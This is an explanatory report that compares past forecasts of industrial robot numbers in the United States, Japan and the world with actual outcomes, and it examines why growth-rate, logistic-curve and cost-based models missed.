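- In the third quarter of 1989, according to the U.S. Commerce Department, new orders were 672 robots. A year at that rate would be about 2,700.
- In the third quarter of 1990 orders were 1,236, or about 4,900 a year.
- Craig Jennings of the robot maker Motoman, interviewed in *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications* (2001), remembered 1990 as a year of about 3,000 robots.

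The 1977 panel's figure for 1990 was between two and a half and four times too high. The panel had expected sales to nearly quadruple between 1985 and 1990, but they fell.

Robot makers repeated the pattern in 1983, when they gave Hogge and Cutchin production plans for the next five years that were too low at first and too high later. They expected to make 3,395 robots in 1984, but the Census Bureau counted 6,534. Their 1985 figure of 5,167 was almost right. They expected to make 8,940 in 1986, when the count was 6,150, and 22,223 in 1988. Many of the 1988 robots would be small teaching robots, but Hogge and Cutchin still valued that year's output at about $807 million. American-made shipments in 1989 were worth $150.6 million.

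If 7,000 robots were in use at the end of 1982 and few wore out, adding the association's delivery figures gives a stock of about 27,600 at the end of 1986. That is growth of 41 percent a year, slightly faster than the top of Hunt and Hunt's range for 1990 required, so at the end of 1986 their forecast would have looked too low.

The stock grew from 27,600 to 37,000 robots in four years, or only about 2,350 a year. The fragmentary evidence above suggests that sales were somewhat higher than this, so factories had probably scrapped a few thousand older machines by 1990. If sales had stayed at their 1986 level, the stock would have reached about 52,500 and the lowest forecast would have been nearly right.

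### The billion-dollar market

Forecasts in dollars missed by more than forecasts of robots in use. Friedrich (1980), in *The Robot Revolution*, a cover story for Time magazine, reported that Wall Street analysts expected growth of about 35 percent a year and sales of more than $2 billion by 1990, while "boosters" talked of $4 billion. Actual orders were $517.4 million, about a quarter of the analysts' figure. Conigliaro, Aron and the Delphi panel had all made their $2 billion forecasts in 1980 dollars, so after adjusting for inflation, orders were only about a sixth of that figure.

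These forecasts also greatly overestimated unit sales. Aron expected factories to buy 21,575 robots in 1990 and Engelberger expected 40,000, but they bought between 3,000 and 5,000. Aron's forecast was at least four times too high for sales and about two and a half times too high for robots in use. The second error is smaller partly because robots in use include those already installed.

The industry had overestimated its growth before. In 1970 robot producers predicted shipments of $1 billion by the early 1980s, but Hogge and Cutchin calculated that shipments in 1983 would be no more than 19 percent of that. Jennings entered the business in about 1980 and heard then that it would reach $1 billion by 1990. It made $1.25 billion in 1999, by Jennings's count in *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications*.

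Even the size of the existing market was uncertain. In April 1983 the Commerce Department estimated the American robot market at $203 million in 1982 and expected $270 million for 1983. Hogge and Cutchin surveyed makers, importers and buyers and found a market of less than $138 million in 1982. They expected $164 million for 1983. They blamed press coverage for part of the overestimate. An industry spokesman told them that people had discovered robots but had not yet started to buy them.

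### Why buyers stopped

The usual explanations for the shortfall are the recession of 1982, the robot industry's dependence on car makers, robots that were harder to use than suppliers had promised, cheap American labor and old factories. Any of these could have kept the number of robots low, but an explanation of why the forecasts failed also has to fit the timing of sales, which did not fall until 1986 or 1987.

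The recession does not explain the shortfall. It did hold sales flat in 1982, after they grew about 50 percent in dollar terms in 1981, and Hunt and Hunt concluded that robot sales, like those of other capital goods, depend on the business cycle. But the industry had more than made up the lost ground by 1986. The economy also grew by about 4 percent a year between 1982 and 1990, faster than the 3.5 percent in Hunt and Hunt's optimistic scenario. The number of robots still fell short of their worse scenario, so overall growth was probably the wrong variable to base a range of forecasts on.

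The robot industry's dependence on car makers seems to best explain the slump in robot sales. Car makers had 50 to 60 percent of the country's robots in the early 1980s, and General Motors alone planned to own 14,000 by 1990. Tech Monitor estimated that General Motors accounted for 40 percent of the market. The Associated Press reported that GMFanuc, the largest seller, lost $90 million of orders from car makers, who said that sales were slow and cash was short. Those orders were worth about a quarter of everything the robot industry sold in 1986. GMFanuc's sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987. The U.S. Commerce Department's assessment also found that car makers' orders dropped after 1986 and that the suppliers most dependent on car makers cut their own investment.

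Two other suppliers, Westinghouse and Cincinnati Milacron, left the industry. The annual trade show had drawn more visitors than expected in 1982, but in 1987, according to Tech Monitor, most of the leading companies stayed away. American robot makers as a group lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and in 1989 they used only 54 percent of their capacity.

Imports largely made up for the slump among American robot makers. Between 1984 and 1989 shipments of American-made robots fell by 33 percent, while imports doubled from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Their combined value rose from about $314 million to $332 million. American factories were spending about as much on robots as before, or somewhat less after inflation, whereas forecasters had expected them to spend several times as much.

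The U.S. Commerce Department complained that early American robots were too complicated and that one large producer chose hydraulic power just as buyers moved to electric motors. Those mistakes explain why buyers switched to Japanese and European robots, but factories that switched still had robots. The mistakes can therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall of 13,000 to 113,000 robots.

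A better explanation is that robots were hard to get working. The Chicago Fed reported that buyers often ran into unforeseen problems when they put the machines into service, and that car makers were struggling with the new technology. Robot makers answered that American manufacturers were too conservative. Both explanations may be right, since a company that has had one bad installation has good reason to be conservative about the next.

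Costs beyond the robot made the problem worse. Friedrich gave the usual case for buying, which was that a typical $40,000 robot cost $4.80 an hour, while a worker often cost $15 to $20. But Tanner and Adolfson, in their study of car plants, priced a single robot for loading a machine at $55,000 and the whole installation at $125,000. In a welding system with 12 robots, the robots were about a third of the $2.5 million total. Buyers told Hogge and Cutchin that getting a robot to work cost between 175 and 500 percent of its purchase price, depending on the type. According to the Delphi panel, most buyers also wanted their money back within two or three years, and the panel did not expect them to accept a longer wait.

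Old factories were one reason for those costs. About 90 percent of the robots sold in 1983 had to work with existing equipment, which was often 10 to 20 years old, so the U.S. Commerce Department was probably right that old machinery discouraged buyers. Old plants kept robot use low throughout the decade, but they do not explain the sudden fall, because factories were just as old during the boom of 1984 and 1985. Forecasters could have known about the old plants in 1983, which counts against their forecasts.

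The cheap-labor explanation has the same weakness, and it also doesn't fit the car industry, where robot sales collapsed. The U.S. Commerce Department contrasted the United States with Japan, Sweden and West Germany, which were short of labor. Cheap labor may well explain why robots spread slowly in small factories and low-wage industries. But car workers were among the best-paid in American manufacturing, and Hunt and Hunt had listed their wages as a reason to expect more robots.

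The U.S. Commerce Department also blamed trade unions for a bias against automation, but the evidence for this is weak. A spokesman for the car workers' union told the Associated Press that the union was often involved from the start and that its members installed the robots. Robot makers told Friedrich that most of the resistance came from managers.

The assessment leaves out competition from other machines. In 1983 the Institute of Industrial Engineers asked its members, who usually wrote the case for buying new equipment, how to raise productivity. About 81 percent said their companies had invested in automated equipment and 29 percent in robots, and they rated automated equipment more effective than robots. The manufacturing director of the world's largest computer maker, which already had 500 robots, told an industry newsletter that it was cheaper to redesign the product so that simpler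 machines could make it. According to Hogge and Cutchin, the director called the robot in such cases "a device looking for an application".

### Growth from a small base

The forecasters also read too much into the first few years of growth. American makers shipped 443 robots to domestic customers in 1979, 808 in 1980 and 1,507 in 1981. Since shipments had nearly doubled each year, a forecast of 35 percent annual growth must have seemed cautious. But shipments were so small that a few large orders could nearly double them, and many orders came from a handful of car companies replacing their welding lines.

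That first market was already filling up. Spot-welding robots made up 43 percent of domestic shipments in 1981. Their shipments fell from 644 that year to 434 in 1982, and makers expected to ship only 372 in 1983. Total robot production still grew in 1982, partly because of the teaching robots, most of which cost under $3,500 and did no factory work. Hogge and Cutchin found that production grew by 30 percent that year counting these machines and by 16 percent without them.

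To keep growing at 35 percent, the industry needed a new use as large as welding. Most forecasters expected it to be assembly, which depended on sensors. In November 1979 a second panel of experts expected the main sensors to go on sale about two years later than the Williamsburg panel had predicted. A forecast of total sales could look reasonable in 1981 even though it relied on assembly, which was still at the pilot stage.

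Earlier factory technology had spread much more slowly. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, went on sale in the 1950s. They made up 2 percent of American machine tools in 1978 and 4.7 percent in 1983, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). Small companies bought few of them in the early years because the machines required special staff and training. A forecaster who started from this history would have expected robots to stay in large companies for a long time.

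### Why the lowest forecast came closest

Hunt and Hunt did start from that history. They expected robots to remain expensive purchases for large firms, perhaps only the 500 largest. Other obstacles they listed were a shortage of engineers who knew robots, the cost of installation, the need to rearrange the factory, and weak economic growth. One company that advertised for an engineer with robot experience had received only one application that showed any. Their interviews convinced them that manufacturers' lack of understanding of the robots already on sale held them back more than a lack of better robots did.

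Hunt and Hunt even warned that several years of 50 percent growth might be followed by no growth or falling sales. Shipments then grew by 68 percent in 1984 and 21 percent in 1985, stood still in 1986 and then fell. But Hunt and Hunt didn't account for this possibility in their forecast. They thought it too pessimistic to assume that the car industry wouldn't recover, and their range for car plants allowed for an error of only about 25 percent in the companies' announced plans. They had no scenario in which the car industry recovered and then stopped buying robots.

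Part of their advantage over the other forecasters was timing. They wrote in early 1983, after a flat year, while Engelberger had written in 1980 and Aron and the trade association in 1981, when sales were nearly doubling. They also weren't selling robots or shares. But only the bottom of their range, 50,000, was close to the actual number. The top was the same as the trade association's, and they refused to call the middle the most likely outcome.

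If someone in 1983 had simply assumed that sales would stay at the 1982 level of 2,100 robots a year, their forecast for 1990 would have been about 24,000, which is 13,000 too low. That much cruder method would have been about as accurate as the closest figure in the table, Hunt and Hunt's minimum, which was 13,000 too high.

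## Forecasts from diffusion curves and cost models: the case of Japan

The American forecasters of the early 1980s mostly chose a growth rate and applied it for the rest of the decade. A few researchers instead used equations in which growth depends on how many robots factories already have, or on what robots cost. Japan was the best country for testing these equations because it had more robots than any other country, and its robot association had recorded shipments of each type since the mid-1970s.

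### The logistic curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new buyers. The simplest equation with this shape is the logistic curve:

U = K / (1 + e^(−c(t − m)))

U is the number of robots in use in year t. K is the ceiling, where the curve levels off. m is the midpoint, the year when the stock reaches half the ceiling, and c sets the speed of adoption. With a ceiling of 100,000, a midpoint of 1985 and a speed of 0.5, a country would have about 7,600 robots in 1980, 50,000 in 1985 and 92,400 in 1990.

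The curve follows from a simple rule about growth:

growth rate = c × (1 − U/K)

The growth rate is close to c while robots are few, half of c when their number reaches half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling. The number of robots added each year is largest at that halfway point.

In 1961, the American economist Edwin Mansfield proposed that this pattern arises because companies hesitate to buy an unfamiliar machine, and each purchase makes it look less risky to the others. If a company becomes more likely to buy the machine as more of its competitors have it, adoption is slow at first, when there are few examples to copy, and slows again when few buyers are left. This gives the growth rule above, with the number of companies as the ceiling. The speed is higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that need a large investment.

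By 1990, when Mansfield published *Robots and the Imitation Process*, researchers had applied the model to dozens of innovations, from diesel locomotives to numerically controlled machine tools, and Mansfield had used it to compare robots in Japan and the United States. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* found that Japan's advantage in robotics grew between research and the market. Japanese firms also generally developed products from outside technology faster and more cheaply than American firms, but had no such advantage with their own technology. Japan's robot industry began with outside technology. According to *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022), a study of Japan from 1978 to 2017, Kawasaki licensed its technology from the American firm Unimation in 1968 and produced Japan's first robot in 1969.

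Mansfield's model counts companies that have started to use a machine. A car maker with 1,000 robots counts the same as a workshop with one, so the model can be right about first purchases and still give little idea of the total number of robots. But a forecaster can look up the model's upper limit, which is the number of companies in the industry.

### Fitting the curve to Japan's robots

Tani (1987), in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, fitted logistic curves to the number of robots in Japanese factories, assuming that each robot lasted about seven years. The paper, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, split Japan's robots into two groups. The "conventional" group, whose numbers were already leveling off, included manual manipulators, fixed-sequence machines and variable-sequence robots. The "advanced"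 group included playback robots (which repeat motions that a worker has taught them), numerically controlled robots and "intelligent" robots.

The curve for the advanced group leveled off at 141,600 robots. It fitted the past closely, but its ceiling was too low. Japan had about 65,000 advanced robots at the end of 1985, just under half the ceiling, so the curve put the midpoint at about that time and implied that yearly additions would peak around 1986. But according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, installations of all types peaked in 1990, at over 60,000.

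Tani's separate comparison of countries suggested that a forecaster could reuse Japan's curve elsewhere by shifting it by each country's lag. With a lag of 4.3 years, the United States should have had at least Japan's end-of-1985 density, 7.5 robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers, by the end of 1990. That would have meant about 145,000 robots, four times the actual number.

### A model based on prices and wages

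A fitted curve does not explain why factories buy robots, and Tani thought it gave decision-makers little insight. The main forecast therefore came from a second model, which links robot prices, wages and the number of robots.

The model starts with a learning curve, the rule that a product gets cheaper by a steady percentage each time makers double the total number they have ever built. In 1980, when Japanese makers had built about 3,300 advanced robots, the average price was 12.6 million yen. In 1985 they had built 84,800 and the price was 7.7 million yen, or about $32,000. Tani's equation for the price, in millions of yen, was

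P = 14.8 × N^(−0.146)

where N is cumulative output in thousands. Doubling N multiplies the price by 2^(−0.146), or 0.904, so each doubling cuts the price by 9.6 percent.

The next equation sets the number of robots per worker. Tani assumed that robots and workers can partly replace each other and that manufacturers choose the cheapest mix. A robot's yearly cost is proportional to its price, because the complete installation costs 2.07 times as much as the robot and companies pay for it over several years. The data for 1980 to 1985 then gave

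U/L = (0.462 × W/P)^3.53

where L is the number of workers and W is the yearly wage. The exponent is the important part. If robots become 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, factories use about 3.5 percent more of them per worker.

A third equation links manufacturing output to the total work needed from people and robots, with 1 percent more output requiring only about 0.13 percent more work. To estimate how many robots makers must build, Tani added the growth in the stock to the replacements for worn-out machines, then added 35 percent for exports and buyers outside manufacturing. Building these robots increases cumulative robot production, which lowers the price again.

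### One pass through the loop

Starting at the end of 1985, with 65,500 advanced robots in use, the loop works as follows:

1. Makers build about 26,800 robots a year. At that rate they need a little over three years to double cumulative output from 84,800 to 169,600.
2. The price falls by 9.6 percent, from about 7.7 million to 6.9 million yen.
3. Wages rise by 2 percent a year, Tani's main assumption, so they are more than 6 percent higher after three years. The price of a robot relative to a worker's wage is then about 15 percent lower.
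4. Robots per worker rise by a factor of about 1.8, and the stock grows to about 117,000.
5. Makers have to supply about 51,000 additional robots and replace some 11,000 old ones. With 35 percent more for other buyers, they build about 85,000.

The 85,000 robots in the last step match the doubling assumed in the first, so the numbers are consistent. If wages did not rise, the same calculation would give only about 54,000 robots. Output would take longer to double, the price would fall more slowly, and growth would fade. If wages rose by 4 percent a year, the calculation would give about 123,000 robots, so output would double sooner and the price would fall faster.

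This is why the forecasts depend so much on wages. With 2 percent wage growth, the model gave about 154,000 advanced robots in 1990 and 365,200 in 1995. With no wage growth, the 1995 figure was 117,500, and with 4 percent it was 1,184,000. Each extra percentage point of yearly wage growth directly adds about 3.5 points to growth in the robot stock, and the price cuts that follow double this to about seven. Raising growth in manufacturing output from zero to 10 percent a year increased the 1995 forecast only from 326,300 to 406,800.

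Tani concluded that the model was too sensitive to wages for forecasting. One reason was that the learning curve ignored inflation, although robot prices tend to rise with wages in the long run. An appendix therefore gives a second version, in which the ratio of price to wage falls by 10.2 percent with each doubling. This version needs no wage forecast. It gave about 104,000 robots for 1990 and 155,000 for 1995, less than half the main forecast for that year.

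The evidence that wages had a strong effect was weak. Tani had six yearly observations, from 1980 to 1985, in which robots became cheaper and more numerous every year. Almost any two series that move steadily for six years will fit an equation of this kind well, even if something else, such as better robots, causes much of the growth.

A comparison of countries was inconclusive. Tani found that among seven countries in 1984, those with higher wages had more robots per worker, and wages accounted for 81 percent of the differences. Adding the United States, which had the highest wages of the eight ($9.19 an hour, against $6.82 in Japan) but few robots, cut the figure to 19 percent. Tani attributed this to the strong dollar and noted that the United States would fit the pattern at 124 yen to the dollar, about half its 1984 value. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that depends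 on wages should work in the country with the highest wages.

Later research points to a weaker effect of price on robot adoption. Adachi and colleagues used Japanese data on robot prices for each kind of job. Prices fell sharply for welding robots and less for assembly robots, so car plants, which use many welding robots, got a larger price cut than electronics plants. Comparing industries is a better test than comparing years, when many other things change too. They found that a 1 percent lower price led to 1.54 percent more robots, less than half of Tani's 3.5 percent. With that figure in Tani's loop, each point of wage growth would add about two points of robot growth instead of seven.

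### How the forecasts did in 1990 and 1995

In 1985, the Japanese robot association used a survey of robot users to forecast that manufacturing would have 161,600 advanced robots in 1990 and 327,400 in 1995. Tani noted that these figures were close to the cost model's main forecast.

There seems to be no published count for 1990 or 1995 under the definition that Tani and the association used. At the end of 1985 Japan had 65,513 advanced robots, or an estimated 93,000 counting variable-sequence robots, which later totals include. Advanced robots were about 70 percent of the wider total in 1985, and their share probably rose afterward because the conventional types were leveling off.

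The nearest figure for 1990 is the 176,000 robots that the Associated Press reported in September 1991, without giving a date or definition. It is probably not the wider count for the end of 1990. *News from the International Federation of Robotics* (Kassler 1996) reported that suppliers installed 387,290 robots in Japan from 1986 to 1995. Even if they had installed robots at the peak level of 60,000 a year from 1991 to 1993, at least 140,000 of the total must have been installed before 1991. Adding the robots from 1981 to 1985 gives at least 219,000. So the press figure either left out variable-sequence robots, as Tani did, or was a year or two old. If it was old, 70 percent of 219,000 gives a rough minimum of about 154,000 advanced robots, which is not far from 176,000.

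The federation put Japan's 1995 stock at 387,290 robots, assuming a ten-year service life and including variable-sequence robots. With Tani's seven-year life, the stock would be roughly 310,000 if installations in 1986 to 1988 stayed near their 1985 level of about 26,000 a year. Taking 70 percent of that gives about 220,000 advanced robots. The right figure for scoring the forecasts is between 220,000 and 387,000, and the table uses both ends.

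| Forecast | 1990 | Forecast ratio (actual: 176,000) | 1995 | Forecast ratio (actual: 220,000–387,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | at most 141,600 | at most 0.8 | at most 141,600 | at most 0.4–0.6 |
| Cost model, no wage growth | 86,400 | 0.5 | 117,500 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Cost model, 2% wage growth | 154,000 | 0.9 | 365,200 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Cost model, 4% wage growth | 282,100 | 1.6 | 1,184,000 | 3.1–5.4 |
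| Cost model, second version | 104,000 | 0.6 | 155,000 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Association's user survey | 161,600 | 0.9 | 327,400 | 0.8–1.5 |

The user survey and the main version of the cost model did well for 1990, and much better than the American forecasts for the same year. They were also easier to make, because they date from 1985 and 1987, when Japan already had tens of thousands of robots. The American forecasts were made between 1980 and 1983, seven to ten years ahead, when the United States had a few thousand.

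The cost model's accuracy for 1990 was also partly luck. Japanese factory wages rose by more than 2 percent a year on average between 1985 and 1990. Putting the actual wage growth into the model would have produced a forecast well above 154,000, and probably a less accurate one. The survey did not have this weakness because it asked the buyers directly.

Neither forecast was clearly better than assuming that Japan's robot stock would grow by the same number every year. On the wider definition, the stock grew by 25,700 robots in 1985. Repeating that increase each year gives about 221,000 robots for 1990 and 350,000 for 1995. The 1995 figure is 10 percent below the published total.

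### After the boom ended

Japan's boom in robot buying ended just after 1990. Annual installations fell from over 60,000 in 1990 to under 30,000 in 1994, during a long economic slump, and recovered only to 36,563 in 1995. The stock kept growing for a while because most of the robots from the boom were still working. But *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* estimates that as many as 20,000 robots went out of use in 1994, about two-thirds of the number installed that year.

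Much of the forecasting error therefore does not show in the 1995 total. The main version of the cost model forecast that Japan's stock would grow by 211,000 advanced robots between 1990 and 1995, but the stock grew by no more than about 168,000, even on the wider definition. By the middle of the decade, the forecast implied nearly 60,000 additional robots a year, before any replacements, while Japan was installing well under 40,000 a year, including replacements.

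Robots kept getting cheaper, but lower prices no longer brought in enough buyers. Kassler reported that the average price worldwide fell 24 percent, from $108,000 in 1991 to $82,000 in 1995. In Tani's equation, a fall of that size would raise the number of robots per worker to more than two and a half times its earlier level, even with no rise in wages.

This was probably partly because car plants had run out of new uses for robots. *Robotization in the Japanese automotive industry* (Kusuda, 1999) found that yearly shipments to Japanese car makers had fallen to 60 percent of their 1991 peak. Kusuda blamed the weak economy and low investment, but also thought that car production was saturated with robots and that no large new application was in sight. Adachi and colleagues attribute the later fall in the robot stock to aging robots and the decline of manufacturing. Companies were slow to replace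 old machines because returns on investment were low throughout the Japanese economy.

Tani's model had no way to represent a slump in investment. Output growth is the only part of it that reflects the state of the economy, and setting that growth to zero for the whole decade lowered the 1995 forecast by only 11 percent. In the model, a manufacturer with no growth still buys a robot whenever it is cheaper than a worker, but in a slump many companies put off buying anything.

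Forecasts that ran past 1995 would have done much worse. Tani's ended that year, but if the stock had kept growing at the pace its main version predicted for 1990 to 1995, Japan would have had about 870,000 advanced robots in 2000. The actual stock of all types was just over 410,000 in 1998 and falling. Annual sales recovered to almost 47,000 robots in 2000, then dropped to 28,400 in 2001, the lowest since the mid-1980s, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*.

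The Japan Robot Association (JARA) now counts only manipulating robots, a narrower definition than in the 1990s. Under this definition, JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries* gives 286,554 robots for 2015, down 3.1 percent from the year before, and JARA reports 450,455 for 2024. Part of the earlier drop comes from the change of definition, but the later decline and recovery in the yearly figures are real. A logistic curve cannot reproduce either, because it never falls and never starts rising again after leveling off.

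### Why an early curve cannot fix its own ceiling

The ceiling is hard to estimate under this growth rule because U/K is close to zero while the stock is small, so growth is almost equal to c whatever K is. A country heading for 100,000 robots and one heading for a million then have nearly the same early figures. The only information about the ceiling is how much growth has slowed so far, and fitting the curve in effect extends that slowdown to the point where growth stops.

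Japan's figures show how unreliable it is to forecast by fitting a logistic curve to a few years of data. On the wider definition, Japan had 46,757 robots in 1983, 67,300 in 1984 and 93,000 in 1985. The logistic curve through these three points has a ceiling of about 264,000. A 1985 count 3 percent higher would have raised the ceiling to about 850,000, and one 3 percent lower would have reduced it to about 170,000. Nobody knew the number of working robots that precisely, because the count depended on an assumed service life.

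Fitting the curve to more years makes it less sensitive to one bad figure, but all the years still come from the early part of the curve. A close fit doesn't show that the estimated ceiling is right, because curves with very different ceilings can fit those years almost equally well. The ceiling becomes clear only after growth has slowed a great deal, when there is little growth left to forecast.

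The ceiling of a diffusion curve can also change. In *The Diffusion of Flexible Automation and Robots*, a study from the same Austrian institute, Haustein and Maier (1981) examined automation in East German industry. They found that the automated share of equipment, measured by value, had grown much more slowly than a 1971 forecast predicted, while the share of workers using automated equipment had grown slightly faster. Logistic curves gave ceilings of 54 percent of equipment and 20 percent of workers.

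Haustein and Maier expected automation to rise past these ceilings, which they read as the limits of one kind of automation, the special-purpose machines that make long runs of identical goods. Most processing time in East German metalworking went into single items and small or medium batches, which such machines handled badly. Robots and computer-controlled machine tools could do some of that work, and Haustein and Maier expected them to start a new logistic curve. A curve fitted to the old machines can't be used to predict the ceiling of the new one.

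## The yearly world forecasts of the United Nations and the robot industry

Most of the earlier forecasters published a single forecast, so their scores depend heavily on the year they wrote it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and the IFR published a new forecast every year in the yearbook *World Robotics*. They produced it together from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and the IFR has continued it alone. Each autumn's edition gave the robot count for the previous year and a forecast that usually ran three years past publication.

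The forecasts came largely from robot makers. According to *Robots Grow in Numbers*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the IFR uses projections by its members, the world's top manufacturers. UNECE and the IFR also ran a quarterly survey of new orders that included most of the largest companies.

UNECE and the IFR counted 720,000 robots in use at the end of 1998 and 71,000 sold that year. At the end of 2025, 5 million were in use, after factories had installed more than 600,000 in a year, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

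### Robots in use

The table gives ten forecasts of the world stock. Outcomes marked "about" are estimates from the installations and growth rates that the IFR published for nearby years. All the figures assume a 12-year service life.

| Year of forecast | Target year | Forecast stock | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 2000 | about 950,000 | about 750,000 | 1.27 |
| 1999 | 2002 | 800,000 | 760,000–800,000 | 1.00–1.05 |
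| 2000 | 2003 | 892,000 | 800,772 | 1.11 |
| 2004 | 2007 | 997,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 2005 | 2008 | 1,041,700 | about 1,030,000 | 1.01 |
| 2011 | 2014 | 1,300,000 | about 1,470,000 | 0.88 |
| 2013 | 2016 | 1,659,500 | 1,828,000 | 0.91 |
| 2014 | 2017 | over 2,000,000 | about 2,120,000 | 0.94 |
| 2016 | 2019 | 2,589,000 | about 2,750,000 | 0.94 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 3,053,000 | about 3,000,000 | 1.0 |

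The forecast for 2000 was the least accurate, because the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 reduced robot sales. In 1998 sales fell by 21 percent in Japan and 75 percent in South Korea. In 1999 UNECE and the IFR lowered their projections, mainly because they now expected Asian markets to stagnate. Their new forecast of 800,000 robots in 2002 was about a year early. Mail & Guardian's *Rise of the machines* (2004) reported that the stock first passed 800,000 at the end of 2003.

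The forecasters then became more optimistic again. By late 2000 robot sales were booming in Europe and North America, and *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001) gives their forecast of 892,000 robots at work in 2003. That was only 11 percent too high, but 743,000 robots were already at work when they made it. They expected an increase of 149,000, and the actual increase was about 58,000.

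The forecasts for 2007 and 2008 were close, even by this stricter test. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) forecast an increase of about 194,000 robots over four years, and the actual increase was about 183,000. Later stock forecasts were too low for most of the 2010s.

These totals include the robots already installed, so continuing the previous year's growth rate would have predicted them nearly as well. In 2000 that rule would have given about 843,000 for 2003, closer than the official forecast of 892,000. In 2016 it would have given about 2.5 million for 2019, 10 percent too low, while the IFR's forecast was 6 percent too low. The official forecast was closer in six of the seven cases where the previous year's growth is known, usually by only a few percentage points. The margin was wide only in 2011, when the stock had barely grown since the financial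 crisis and the rule would have missed the recovery altogether.

### Robots installed each year

Yearly installations are a much harder test. The next table compares the official forecasts with two naive rules. The "no change" rule assumes that installations in the target year will equal those in the last full year. The "same growth" rule repeats the last full year's percentage change every year until the target year. In 1998, for example, sales fell from 85,000 to 71,000, so a forecast made in 1999 for 2002 would have been 71,000 under the no-change rule and about 35,000 under the same-growth rule.

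| Year of forecast | Target year | Forecast installations | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Ratio for no change | Ratio for same growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2002 | 97,000 | 68,600 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 2002 | 2005 | 104,000 | 120,000 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 2004 | 2007 | 106,000 | 114,000 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 2005 | 2008 | 121,000 | 113,000 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 2011 | 2014 | 167,000 | 220,571 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 9.1 |
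| 2012 | 2015 | over 200,000 | 253,748 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| 2013 | 2016 | 191,800 | about 300,000 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 2014 | 2017 | about 281,000 | about 398,000 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | about 380,000 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | 2021 | over 600,000 | 526,144 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 2022 | 583,520 | 552,946 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The 2014 figure comes from ASME's report that the IFR expected 200,000 installations that year and growth of 12 percent a year until 2017.

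### Smooth forecasts and a jumpy market

Until 2005, UNECE and the IFR forecast almost the same growth in robot sales every time. They forecast 8 percent a year in 1999, 7.5 percent in 2002, 7.4 percent in 2003 (*UN Report Predicts Robot Sales Recovery*, 2003), close to 7 percent in 2004 (*IFR/UNECE 2004 World Robotics survey*, 2005) and 6.1 percent in 2005. Actual growth varied far more, from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of about 24 percent between 1999 and 2008. Sales did not grow by between 3 and 14 percent in any of those ten years.

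The forecast for 2002 shows how this affects a score. Sales reached the forecast level of 97,000 in 2000, two years early, and then fell for the next two years. The industry did not see the slump coming. *Solid growth for robotics in the year 2000* (2001), an industry insider's market review, described the leading indicators for 2001 as "quite positive". Sales then dropped by 21 percent in 2001, and by nearly 40 percent in Japan, according to IndustryWeek's *Robot Sales Slump In 2001* (2005). The boom and the slump largely canceled out in the stock of robots, which is why the 1999 forecast looks good in the first table and bad in the second.

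Part of the 1999 error came from the assumed service life. UNECE and the IFR expected the robots from Japan's peak year, 1990, to be due for replacement around 2002, so they forecast that Japanese sales would climb back to 43,000 that year. Japan bought only about 25,000. A fixed service life doesn't account for factories keeping old robots running when business is poor, or retiring them without buying new ones.

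The 2005 forecast looks good partly by chance. UNECE and the IFR forecast growth of 6 percent a year, but sales jumped to 120,000 in 2005 and then hardly moved until 2008. If they had extended the same growth by one more year, to 2009, they would have forecast about 128,000 robots. Actual sales that year were 60,000, because the financial crisis cut them almost in half. A forecast of no growth after 2005 would also have been twice the actual figure.

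Jan Karlsson, who was responsible for the UNECE survey, argued in 2004 that companies buy robots in recessions too, because robots cut costs as well as adding capacity. Companies still bought 60,000 robots in 2009, but many postponed purchases, and sales doubled in 2010.

### Too low, then too high

After the crisis, the forecasts went from too high to too low. In 2011 the IFR forecast 167,000 installations for 2014, but the market almost reached that figure already in 2011. *IFR all time high for industrial robots*, a notice from the North American trade association A3, quotes an IFR spokesman, Sakakibara, calling the forecast "rather optimistic". *World Robotics 2013* (2013) uses the same phrase alongside a forecast of 191,800 for 2016, when the actual number was about 300,000.

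The robot makers' projections in the early 2010s were much too low, probably in part because of caution after 2009. The forecasters expected growth of about 5 or 6 percent a year, roughly what they had always expected, but the market grew by about 17 percent a year from 2012 to 2016, with much of the growth in China. The robot makers' incentive to exaggerate the market's prospects therefore can't be the main cause of error in this series.

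Some of the shortfall also came from changes in which robots the IFR counted. Its 2012 figure for China left out robots from Chinese manufacturers, while its 2015 world total included about 20,400 of them, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016). Several companies in South Korea first reported in 2015, adding perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 more. *Industrial robots survive economic slowdown* (2012) gives the IFR's forecast of more than 200,000 robots for 2015. If that forecast used the narrower count, the changes in coverage account for about half of the miss.

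The IFR then raised its growth forecasts to match recent growth, from 12 percent a year in its 2014 forecast to at least 13 percent in 2016 and 14 percent in 2018. IFR's *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018) gave the 14 percent figure and forecast more than 600,000 installations in 2021. But installations rose by only 6 percent in 2018 and fell by about 10 percent in 2019, as car and electronics makers cut back.

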